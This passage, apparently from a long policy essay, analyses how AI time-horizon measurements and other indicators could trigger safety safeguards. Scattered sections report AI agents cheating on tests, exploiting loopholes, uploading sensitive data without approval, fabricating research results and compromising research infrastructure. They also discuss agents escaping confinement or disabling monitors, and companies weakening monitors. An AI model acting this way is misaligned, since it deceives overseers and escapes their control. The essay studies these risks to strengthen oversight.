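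Anyone who chooses this rule also has to accept that measurement noise will sometimes set it off. With an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, a model whose true horizon is about 6 hours would set off a 14-hour trigger half the time. Its true horizon would have to be below about 2 hours 40 minutes to avoid setting off the trigger in 97.5% of tests. At the ceiling, a single task can decide the result. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

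Running the same tasks again barely reduces the error, because most of it comes from the choice of tasks. The next model would be tested on the same tasks, and models tend to do well or badly on the same ones. If a suite overstates one model's time horizon, it will probably overstate the next model's too, so a second alarm from the same suite is weak confirmation of the first.

A developer that can choose its own task suite can also narrow the interval without learning more about the model. Suppose 100 tasks belong to ten families, and a model that solves one task in a family solves them all. The suite then contains only ten independent pieces of evidence, so an analyst who resamples the 100 tasks separately gets an interval about three times too narrow on a logarithmic scale. For an estimate of five hours, this could lower the upper bound from 20 hours to less than 8. Resampling whole families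 prevents the mistake, but only if someone other than the developer decides which tasks belong together.

Another way to pass is to pick a field in which AI does badly. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for its software tasks. A suite of such tasks would contain many failures and might produce a narrow interval far below the threshold. The result could be accurate but provide little evidence about the abilities that worried the policy's designer. Even METR, which has no incentive to report a low figure, changed the mix of task difficulty in TH1.1, which it attributes to having no rigid criteria for selecting tasks.

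Bias is the most serious failure because it can put the true horizon above the upper bound while the interval looks reassuringly narrow. With an interval like the one for Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, if every measured horizon were 1.5 times too short, the upper bound would fall below the true horizon 16% of the time instead of 2.5%. If measured horizons were 2.3 times too short, this would happen about half the time. On the original suite, which has a wider interval, it would happen about 20% of the time with the same 2.3-fold bias. Adding tasks narrows the interval, so it can make a trigger less safe if the bias isn't corrected.

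Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be a small example of this. According to the post *how to game the metr plot*, the model completed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, give or take 15 percentage points, and none between two and four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours. METR's curve gave 59 minutes, and METR later listed the upper end of the model's interval as 94 minutes. The evidence is thin because there were few tasks of this length.

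METR's change of task suite provides a partial check on its intervals. METR lists estimates from both suites for seven models. The new estimate fell below the original interval for one of them, a 2023 version of GPT-4, and within it for the other six. This is mildly reassuring about random error, but it is almost no test of bias shared by both suites, because they have 155 tasks in common and METR timed people in much the same way for both.

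### Rules for models that no suite can bound

Since Opus 4.6, a trigger that uses TH1.1 has needed a rule for models whose upper bound is missing. The simplest rule is to treat such a model as having crossed the line. This keeps the burden of proof on the company and gives it a reason to pay for new tasks. For Opus 4.6, the safeguard would have started in February 2026 and continued at least until Kinniment and colleagues published results with longer tasks on 20 November. Closer monitoring for those nine months would be a modest burden for this protection, but a pause in training new models could make a company lose its competitive position, even though the model's true horizon might have been below the line.

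Acting on the lower bound avoids most of these false alarms. The lower bound for Opus 4.6 was about five hours, so a 14-hour trigger would not have fired. However, the safeguard also starts much later. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the interval stays as wide as it was for Opus 4.6, the lower bound reaches any given threshold 13 months after the upper bound does. By then the true horizon is almost certainly past the threshold. This rule puts the burden of proof back on those who fear the model, and makes sense only for a safeguard so disruptive that a company should not start it without near certainty.

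A company can also extrapolate the trend from the last model that the suite measured well. This takes almost no effort and gives an estimate on the day a new model appears, but it is hard to know which trend to use. On TH1.1, METR found that time horizons doubled every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for those since 2024. Starting from Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, these rates give horizons of 13 and 19 hours for 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. For 20 November 2026, they give 36 and 89 hours, which are on opposite sides of a 40-hour danger threshold.

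A trend also misses sudden jumps, the changes that are most important for a trigger to catch. A trend-based forecast would have put Opus 4.6's horizon at eight or nine hours, but METR measured 12. Carrying forward the top of the Opus 4.5 interval instead gives 18 to 21 hours, enough to set off a 14-hour trigger. This keeps the burden of proof on the company, though the figure becomes less informative each month without a new measurement.

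The remaining option, requiring a new suite within a set time, is the only one that would improve the measurement, but it is slow and costs the most up front. Almost ten months passed between TH1.1 and the November results. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow more than sixfold in that time, so developers of a new suite have to design tasks well beyond the abilities of the models they can test when they start. Recruiting people to attempt the tasks is also an obstacle. A 160-hour task takes four weeks of full-time work, and Lee expects that many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to attempt one.

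According to Newsroom America, the lengths of METR's new long tasks are estimates, so upper bounds based on them may need a generous allowance for shared error. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking how difficulty for AI rises with human completion time whenever evaluators add longer tasks to a suite. If the longest tasks are no harder for AI than those half as long, adding them has raised the suite's ceiling less than their lengths suggest.

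A deadline also needs a rule for the months before it, or a company could gain by working slowly. For cheap safeguards such as monitoring, the company can immediately treat the model as having crossed the threshold. For a halt to training, it can keep using the last reliable upper bound for a limited period, perhaps six months, while an outside evaluator builds the new tasks. The halt begins if that period ends without a usable measurement.

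## Requiring agreement across task suites and success thresholds

Any single upper bound can be wrong, so a company might prefer to start a costly safeguard only when several measurements agree. It could compare horizons from different task suites, or the 50% and 80% horizons from the same suite. How much this helps depends on how the trigger combines the measurements and on whether they tend to be wrong together.

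### Any, all or most

Suppose a company measures a model's horizon in three ways. Each measurement lands on the wrong side of the danger threshold 20% of the time, whether the true horizon is above it or below. For simplicity, the action line is at the danger threshold. If the errors are independent, the chances are:

all three wrong = 0.2³ = 0.8%

at least one wrong = 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

at least two wrong = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

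If any one of the three measurements can set off the trigger, a single error is enough to cause a false alarm, but a miss requires errors in all three. Requiring all three to agree makes a single error enough to cause a miss.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement alone | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of three fires | 49% | 0.8% |
| Two of three must agree | 10% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 49% |

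Only the two-of-three rule produces both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single measurement. It is not always the best choice, though, because the two errors are rarely equally bad. If the model is equally likely to be above or below the threshold before the tests, the any-one rule has the lowest expected harm once a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. The all-agree rule is best only if a false alarm is more than four times as bad as a miss, which is hard to defend for loss of control. These ratios depend on the prior probability that the model is above the threshold. If that probability is only 10%, a miss has to be more than 36 times as bad as a false alarm before the any-one rule is best.

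### When measurements share their errors

Three measurements that use the same tasks, human timings or agent software will often be wrong together. As a simple model, suppose that with probability c all three give the same answer, right or wrong, and that otherwise their errors are independent. Then c is the correlation between the errors, and each rule's error rate is

c × 20% + (1 − c) × the rate for independent errors

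| Correlation | Two of three: errors in each direction | All agree: false alarms | All agree: misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.8% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 10% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 16% | 26% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two-of-three rule loses half its advantage over a single measurement. The all-agree rule does worse, because its false alarms are 13 times as common as with independent errors and it still misses a third of dangerous models.

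METR's two published suites share 155 tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that the datasets also share 1,707 runs and concluded that they are not independent replications. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent either. If they were, METR's standard kind of curve would predict that a model's attempts at a given task all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happens in 83% of cases.

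Agent software can affect a model's results on every suite at once. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested models on long desktop computer tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of them when it could take one action per step, and 18.2% when it could take several. If a company tested a model on three suites with the weaker set-up, all three horizons would probably be too low, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. The same would happen if the people who timed the tasks for all three suites were unusually fast. A second measurement is therefore most useful when another organisation writes the tasks, times the people and builds the agent.

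### The 50% and 80% horizons

The 80% horizon is the easiest second figure to obtain, because METR calculates it from the same test. For Claude Opus 4.6 it is about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon of 12 hours. One advantage of using it as a trigger input is that it is still far below the 16-hour ceiling, in a range where TH1.1 has many tasks. Marcus similarly points out that METR's tasks leave plenty of room to measure further progress if models have to succeed 80% of the time, and even more at 95%.

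The 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times as long as the 80% horizon, so the ratio depends only on the slope, β. The table applies this formula to Zhao's estimates of the slopes and 50% horizons, which are based on METR's TH1.1 data but differ somewhat from METR's own estimates. Gemini 3 Pro is a Google model from late 2025.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 h 38 min | 55 min | 4.0 |
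| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 54 min | 52 min | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5 h 36 min | 68 min | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 4 min | 68 min | 9.8 |

Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but the same 80% horizon. A model's success rate falls more gradually with task length, which raises the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, if it does unusually well on long tasks or fails some easy ones. METR attributed Opus 4.5's flat curve to success on longer tasks, in an announcement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. A commenter there noted that the model solved a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours long, but about half of those between four and 16 hours. Most of the shorter tasks were about cybersecurity, so the mix of subjects may have flattened the curve too.

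Short tasks affect the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon because they help determine the slope, β, which appears in an exponent. If β rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the 50% horizon stays the same, the 80% horizon grows by 39%. A few failures on tasks of several minutes can cause a change of that size. Noise in the human times also lowers the 80% horizon. METR suggests that correcting for it might add about 20%, though anything from 0 to 50% is plausible, whereas the same correction lowers the 50% horizons of the best models. An underestimated 80% horizon will therefore tend to delay a trigger that requires both horizons to exceed their thresholds.

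A trigger that requires agreement across success thresholds could have missed two models from late 2025. Suppose it requires a 50% horizon of at least four hours and an 80% horizon of at least 30 minutes. On METR's original suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. Each model met one requirement but not the other, so neither would have set off the trigger. Both would have set it off if meeting either requirement were enough.

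A policy also has to define the 80% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates the success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length from the success rate on a randomly chosen task of that length. The second rate is lower at the 80% level, because unusually hard tasks reduce it more than unusually easy ones raise it. For a model that was apparently Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes using the average-difficulty definition and 5 minutes using the random-task one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. METR's researchers replied that the random-task definition is correct and that their method comes close to it, but they doubted the 5-minute estimate. One of them suspected that noisy estimates of how long the tasks take humans had made the tasks look more varied in difficulty than they are.

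### Retries and single attempts

Marcus's objection that 50% is a low bar is sound for someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised. For loss of control, the required reliability depends on whether the agent can try again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes a measure for each case. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

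An agent looking for a flaw in the software that confines it may fail many times without anyone noticing, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt had a 50% chance and the attempts were independent, the agent would succeed at least once in four attempts 94% of the time. Real attempts are much less independent. METR found that GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so repeating them would raise its success rate from about half to at most about two thirds. That limit probably understates the danger from a persistent agent, because each test run starts afresh, whereas a real agent could learn from its failures.

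If a failed attempt to disable a monitoring system would alert the staff, the agent gets only one attempt, and a low success rate offers some protection. But a safety reviewer should not wait for 80% success, because a one-in-three chance of a successful escape is already far too high. Extrapolating METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of roughly one in three on 40-hour tasks. A reviewer who saw only the 80% horizon of 70 minutes could easily conclude that the model was unable to complete such tasks.

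The 80% horizon is also a weaker measure of consistency than it seems. Merlet Echavarría, as Zhao reports, estimated the task length at which models have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row, and found it was on average only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, that would be roughly five hours. If attempts were independent, four successes in a row would require an 84% success rate on each, and the corresponding horizon would be shorter than the model's 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Much of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore comes from differences between tasks. A model with a short 80% horizon can still be very dependable at some long tasks, and a reviewer can't assume that none of those are dangerous.

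Reliability matters more for automating AI research, where errors that people have to find and correct limit the speed-up, so an 80% horizon is a sensible input to a trigger for that danger. But a fixed success rate gets harder to justify as tasks get longer, because people fail long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fitted a curve to METR's human attempts and estimated a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. Poor incentives probably lowered that figure, but a trigger that requires 80% success on such tasks may not fire until AI has an ability that most experts lack.

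### Horizons in other kinds of work

A different suite can provide more independent evidence, but it may measure a different ability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine existing benchmarks and found large differences in time horizon.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and competition mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
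| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

METR treats each individual result as noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts, and some published only an overall score, so for those METR had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The broad differences between suites still matter for a trigger. If a computer-use suite gives horizons 50 times shorter than a software suite and both double every 3.6 months, requiring both to reach the same action line delays the trigger by about 20 months compared with using the software suite alone. The designer could instead give each suite its own line, but would then have to judge what computer-use horizon would be dangerous.

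Some suites can't provide a useful horizon. On one video benchmark, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, because video length has little effect on difficulty. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%.

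Ordinary office work might fail that test. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from across the US economy. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, from an average of 60%. This is an 8% rise in the odds of failure per doubling of task length. In about half the job families, the researchers could not distinguish the effect of task length from zero.

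Because the curve is so flat, small changes in the scoring standard greatly change the time horizon. The curve fitted by Mertens and colleagues crosses 50% at about 100 hours if the work only has to be minimally sufficient. If the work has to match an average worker's quality, the curve crosses 50% at 2.6 hours, although the average success rate falls only from 60% to 50%. A trigger that required agreement from this suite would depend almost entirely on how strictly the raters graded.

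OSWorld 2.0 can't measure 50% horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, because neither model completed half the tasks in any length range. Both completed 20 to 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes. The suite's 108 tasks take people a median of 1.6 hours, and many involve several applications or messages that change the assignment halfway through. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of all the tasks.

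The time people needed for a task predicted its difficulty for agents well only for the longer tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* classed a task as easy for agents if five models averaged more than 70% of the available partial credit, and hard if they averaged less than 30%. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents. But of the tasks that take people under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. For example, a person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, while an agent that sees occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be. XLANG Lab concluded that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partially to computer use.

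This is good evidence against treating a software horizon as a measure of general ability, but weaker evidence that a model couldn't escape control, because an agent with command-line access may never need to click on anything. In these tests, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, sometimes by taking information directly from an application's internal state. A company worried about escape should not discount a long software horizon because a model handles pop-ups poorly.

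### Agreement to start or agreement to stop

Requiring agreement before acting removes much of the caution that the company gained by choosing a high percentile for the upper bound. For a model exactly at the action line, requiring all three independent upper bounds to reach the line raises the chance of a miss from 2.5% to 7.3% if the bounds are set at the 97.5th percentile, and from 10% to 27% if they are set at the 90th.

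Requiring three suites to agree could restore the 2.5% chance of failing to fire at the action line if the rule used roughly the 99th percentile of each measurement, but averaging is better if the suites measure the same ability. Suppose a model's true horizon is half the action line, and each of three measurements is as precise as TH1.1 was for Opus 4.5. A single upper bound would set off a false alarm about 62% of the time. Requiring all three to agree, with the higher percentile, would lower this to 46%. Calculating one upper bound from the geometric mean of the three estimates would lower it to 18%, with the same 2.5% chance of failing to fire at the line. Averaging uses each estimate's distance from the line, while the agreement rule uses only whether each upper bound crosses it. But averaging also relies on the measurements being independent, and at a correlation of 0.5 its false-alarm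 rate would be 48%.

Averaging time horizons across different abilities makes no sense. The geometric mean of a 12-hour software horizon and a 15-minute computer-use horizon is under two hours, which describes neither ability.

Defenders of agreement can reply that any one measurement should be enough to start a safeguard, but all measurements should have to agree before it stops. On a single set of results, this is the same as the any-one rule, with its 49% false-alarm rate in the example. The rules differ when the company tests again. If three independent measurements are each wrong 20% of the time, all three would wrongly clear a dangerous model in 0.8% of retests and correctly clear a harmless one in 51%. A false alarm could therefore last through several rounds of testing, and longer if the company reuses the same tasks, since the same errors are likely to recur.

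Even so, the reply is persuasive for safeguards that take few resources to continue, such as closer monitoring. Letting any one measurement start the safeguard also makes it harder to game the trigger by adding a suite on which AI does badly. If all the measurements had to agree, one such suite could keep the trigger from ever firing.

A 49% false-alarm rate would be hard to sustain for a halt to training, so requiring two of three suites to agree is a reasonable compromise if the suites are largely independent. Two suites that share tasks or human times should count as one. Ending either kind of safeguard should require agreement among all the suites relevant to the danger, including at least one with tasks that the company did not use when the trigger fired. The policy also needs a way to retire saturated suites, because if a missing upper bound counts as above the line, one saturated suite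 would keep the safeguard running indefinitely, whatever the results on the others.

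## Pairing the horizon with other indicators

Adding task suites does not help with dangers that no suite measures. A horizon test gives one agent a fixed task, and a program scores the result. Kwa and colleagues listed ways these tasks differ from real work, several of which Witkin quotes: the tasks involve no other agents, rarely require the agent to save a scarce resource, and seldom punish a mistake. The test also can't show how fast a company's research is moving, or whether its models stay within the limits people set for them.

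Other indicators can fill some of these gaps if the designer decides in advance how each one may affect the trigger. An indicator used to confirm the horizon raises or lowers the probability that a model has passed the danger threshold. One used to override the horizon starts a safeguard even if the horizon is short. One used to replace it provides the estimate when a task suite is saturated or nobody has tested the model.

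| Indicator | What it adds to a horizon | Best role | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research acceleration | Whether AI is speeding up AI development | Override | Outsiders can rarely check it |
| Capability index | An estimate above the suite's ceiling | Replace | Rough conversion into hours |
| Success on the company's own work | Messy tasks that somebody needs done | Confirm | Staff change what they delegate |
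| Judgment tasks | Choosing goals and assessing ideas | Confirm | People have to score the results |
| Expenditure horizon | Value for money in open-ended research | Replace | Only one project so far |
| Conduct | What a model does without permission | Override | Depends on how closely the company looks |

### Research acceleration

METR expects two developments before any serious risk of an AI takeover, and one of them is the automation of AI research. Measuring that automation directly is therefore a closer indicator of the risk than a time horizon is. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and computing power, headcounts, spending on agents and internal surveys. According to thezvi, they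 also held about 15 interviews with key staff, though Anthropic excluded the most sensitive topics.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A trigger set at a twofold speed-up would fire if it used the upper bound but not if it used the best estimate, so this indicator needs the same decision about burden of proof as the horizon.

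METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that rate by about 1.7. A policy that sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up needs to specify whether it compares progress with the past or with what the company could do without AI.

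Critics have proposed other explanations for the acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord, as Rodriguez reports, points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with its competitors' progress than with its own past, so the company may partly have been catching up. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. However, METR repeated the analysis with different benchmarks, models and statistical methods, and nearly every version gave a speed-up of around two. METR also took the twofold figure more seriously because of evidence the critics could not see.

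That last point is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from its report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. That argument is reasonable, but a trigger could still use acceleration. If the policy lets the outside evaluator declare that the line has been crossed, the public needs to trust the evaluator but doesn't need to know what caused the speed-up. In this case, Anthropic made the declaration itself, based on what it expected.

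Acceleration also lowers the action line. Suppose a company's horizons used to double every seven months, its danger threshold is 40 hours, and lead time and lag add up to seven months. At the old pace, the action line is 20 hours. If horizon growth speeds up by the same factor as the index, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 puts the line between 16 and 5 hours, and a twofold speed-up puts it at 10 hours. The designer has to choose the line before the horizon test, and the cautious choice is 5 hours.

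Staff opinions are much weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight because respondents put little effort into them and one person's gain does not translate into the same gain for a whole company. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a survey of model use for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk. A designer should not use such surveys to start or stop any safeguard.

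Anthropic also publishes the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. The figure has been 26% since August, and Claude takes some part in more than 90% of the work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). This measure is more useful than a poll because Anthropic can repeat it every month, but deciding which work Claude "leads" still takes judgment. Having an outsider classify a sample of the work would help.

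### Capability indices

A capability index can produce a score for a model that has never taken METR's test. The research group Epoch AI developed the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on one scale. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

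expected score = σ(a(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. This is METR's curve with an estimated difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. A new, harder benchmark can extend the scale without anyone having to time a person on a 160-hour task, as long as some models have been tested on both it and the older ones.

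The disadvantage is that the index's scale has no unit that relates to danger. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts points into hours using a rule of thumb from the models METR has tested, that about five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. If the last model with a reliable 80% horizon was at one hour and its successor scores 15 points more, the successor's 80% horizon would be about eight hours. But if, above the suite's ceiling, a doubling takes seven points, it would be less than four and a half hours. The conversion also depends on the human times behind METR's horizons, so errors in those times carry over when the index is expressed in hours.

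The index works better as a check on growth. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Under the five-point rule, these rates correspond to doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months, close to the 3.6 months from METR's horizons. This agreement is encouraging, but the two measures are not independent, because the rule comes from METR's data and both favour tasks that a program can score.

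A company's own index is harder to compare with public ones. Anthropic's covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. According to *Epoch AI*, the internal and public scores are not comparable because too few results connect the two sets of data. A policy should therefore specify a version of the index and require the company to rescore its older models whenever it changes the benchmarks.

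### Success on real work

OpenAI estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate doubled to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

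These rates are enough to estimate a rough horizon on real work. The figures below come from placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's curve through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Two points determine the curve exactly and leave no way to check how well it fits. The 80% figures also extrapolate to tasks much shorter than any in the data. The contrast between the two horizons still helps with Naam's critique, which relies on the 80% level.

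Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do for the people who build it. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours. On real tasks inside Google, AI's 80% horizon is only about nine minutes of human time. Specialists' tenfold speed advantage is too small to explain the gaps, which are 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. Naam also thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks that a program can mark.

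The size of the gap is less certain than it looks. The benchmark horizon is an estimate converted from ECI scores, not a direct measurement. If the specialists account for the full factor of ten, a 3.3-fold gap remains at OpenAI, or less than nine points on the index under the five-point rule. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder work of the same length, the measurement understates growth. By the rough calculation above, growth was also much faster at the 50% level than at the 80% level Naam uses.

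More fundamentally, low success rates didn't prevent a speed-up. Anthropic staff told METR that AI accelerates their research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. A researcher who gives an agent ten ideas and discards seven failures can still be much faster than before. Some tasks also count as successes only because a human helped. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's data up to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

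Naam makes a persuasive case about forecasts that AI will soon do months of real work unaided. In a safeguard trigger, however, the data are better suited to confirming a time-horizon measurement than to overriding it. They can show that a rise on the benchmark carries over to messy work, or help a designer convert a danger threshold between the benchmark's scale and that of messy work. They are less suited to overriding a measurement because the failures they record may have little to do with the danger. For example, if the danger is rogue replication, a model's failures at writing code for OpenAI's servers are little evidence that it can't rent servers of its own.

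### Judgment and money

In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models still do badly at research tasks whose results no program can check, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning works well where software can mark an answer but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

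Proposing evaluations and judging them are most informative as tasks when measured together. An AI that produced one useful evaluation in a hundred could still be valuable to a company if another AI could pick it out. As long as models are poor at both tasks, people have to read all hundred. OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. According to iXBT, post-training and safety staff attributed all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people. Some pretraining staff, it reports, had developed solutions jointly with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with important ideas.

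None of the AI-designed evaluations was useful, but this is weak evidence if the sample was small. If METR's staff had rated 20 proposals and found none useful, the true rate of useful ones could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Continued failure should therefore lower the estimated danger only slightly. The first clear successes would matter more, since they would suggest that AI was starting to take over a part of research that still depends on humans.

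METR's expenditure horizon, introduced in July 2026, does not require a pass mark. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget covers all costs, including human labour, running the model and computing power for experiments.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Interviews with two leading contributors, and a separate estimate by Claude Opus 4.6, both suggested that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave agents an already highly optimised version and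 up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The resulting horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

At METR's prices, $3,300 pays for a little over 20 hours of human work, a tiny fraction of the roughly $250,000 of human effort in the whole project. But a designer could keep raising the budget without recruiting anyone to complete a longer task, which makes the measure a promising replacement when a suite reaches its ceiling. It isn't ready yet, because METR calls the human cost very uncertain, tested only one project and did not include the newest models. Agents also worked alone, so the result is little evidence of how much they speed up people. Several agents tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

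### Conduct

Cheating can also make the measured horizon itself unreliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, broke rules or exploited loopholes more often than any public model METR had tested. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them left too little data for a usable estimate. METR considered none of the figures robust. The 24-fold difference equals more than 16 months of growth at a doubling time of 3.6 months. A trigger should treat such a horizon as missing. Otherwise, a model could stay below the threshold by cheating on tasks it might have been able to do.

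Conduct also matters in its own right, because two models with a 12-hour horizon can differ completely in whether they stop when they reach a restriction, which bears directly on loss of control. In about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. At that rate, a company whose agents carried out 10,000 such tasks a day would see about 25 cases daily. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that hosted its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

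Transformer reports that OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol behaved this way because it was too eager to finish the task and read instructions too permissively. The model tended to treat anything the user had not explicitly forbidden as allowed. OpenAI's examples include uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results.

Such behaviour is better evidence of recklessness than of a wish to escape, but a safeguard has to deal with both. It should trigger closer monitoring, restricted internet access or a suspension of the affected work, even if the model's time horizon is below 14 hours.

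A clean record shouldn't have the opposite effect, partly because the number of recorded incidents depends on the monitor. Anthropic's live monitoring blocked one in 47,000 decisions in a sample of more than a billion, according to Infobae, while a later review of selected records flagged one or two cases per thousand. Both rates can be right, since blocking an action requires more certainty than flagging it. But a trigger that counted only blocked actions would give a company an incentive to weaken its monitor. It is better to base the trigger on the severity of confirmed incidents and to check the monitor with planted cases.

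### When a second indicator changes the decision

Capability indicators and conduct enter the decision in different places. Evidence about capability changes the probability that the model has passed the danger threshold. A reviewer can calculate the change with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a finding is if the model is above the threshold with how probable it is if the model is below:

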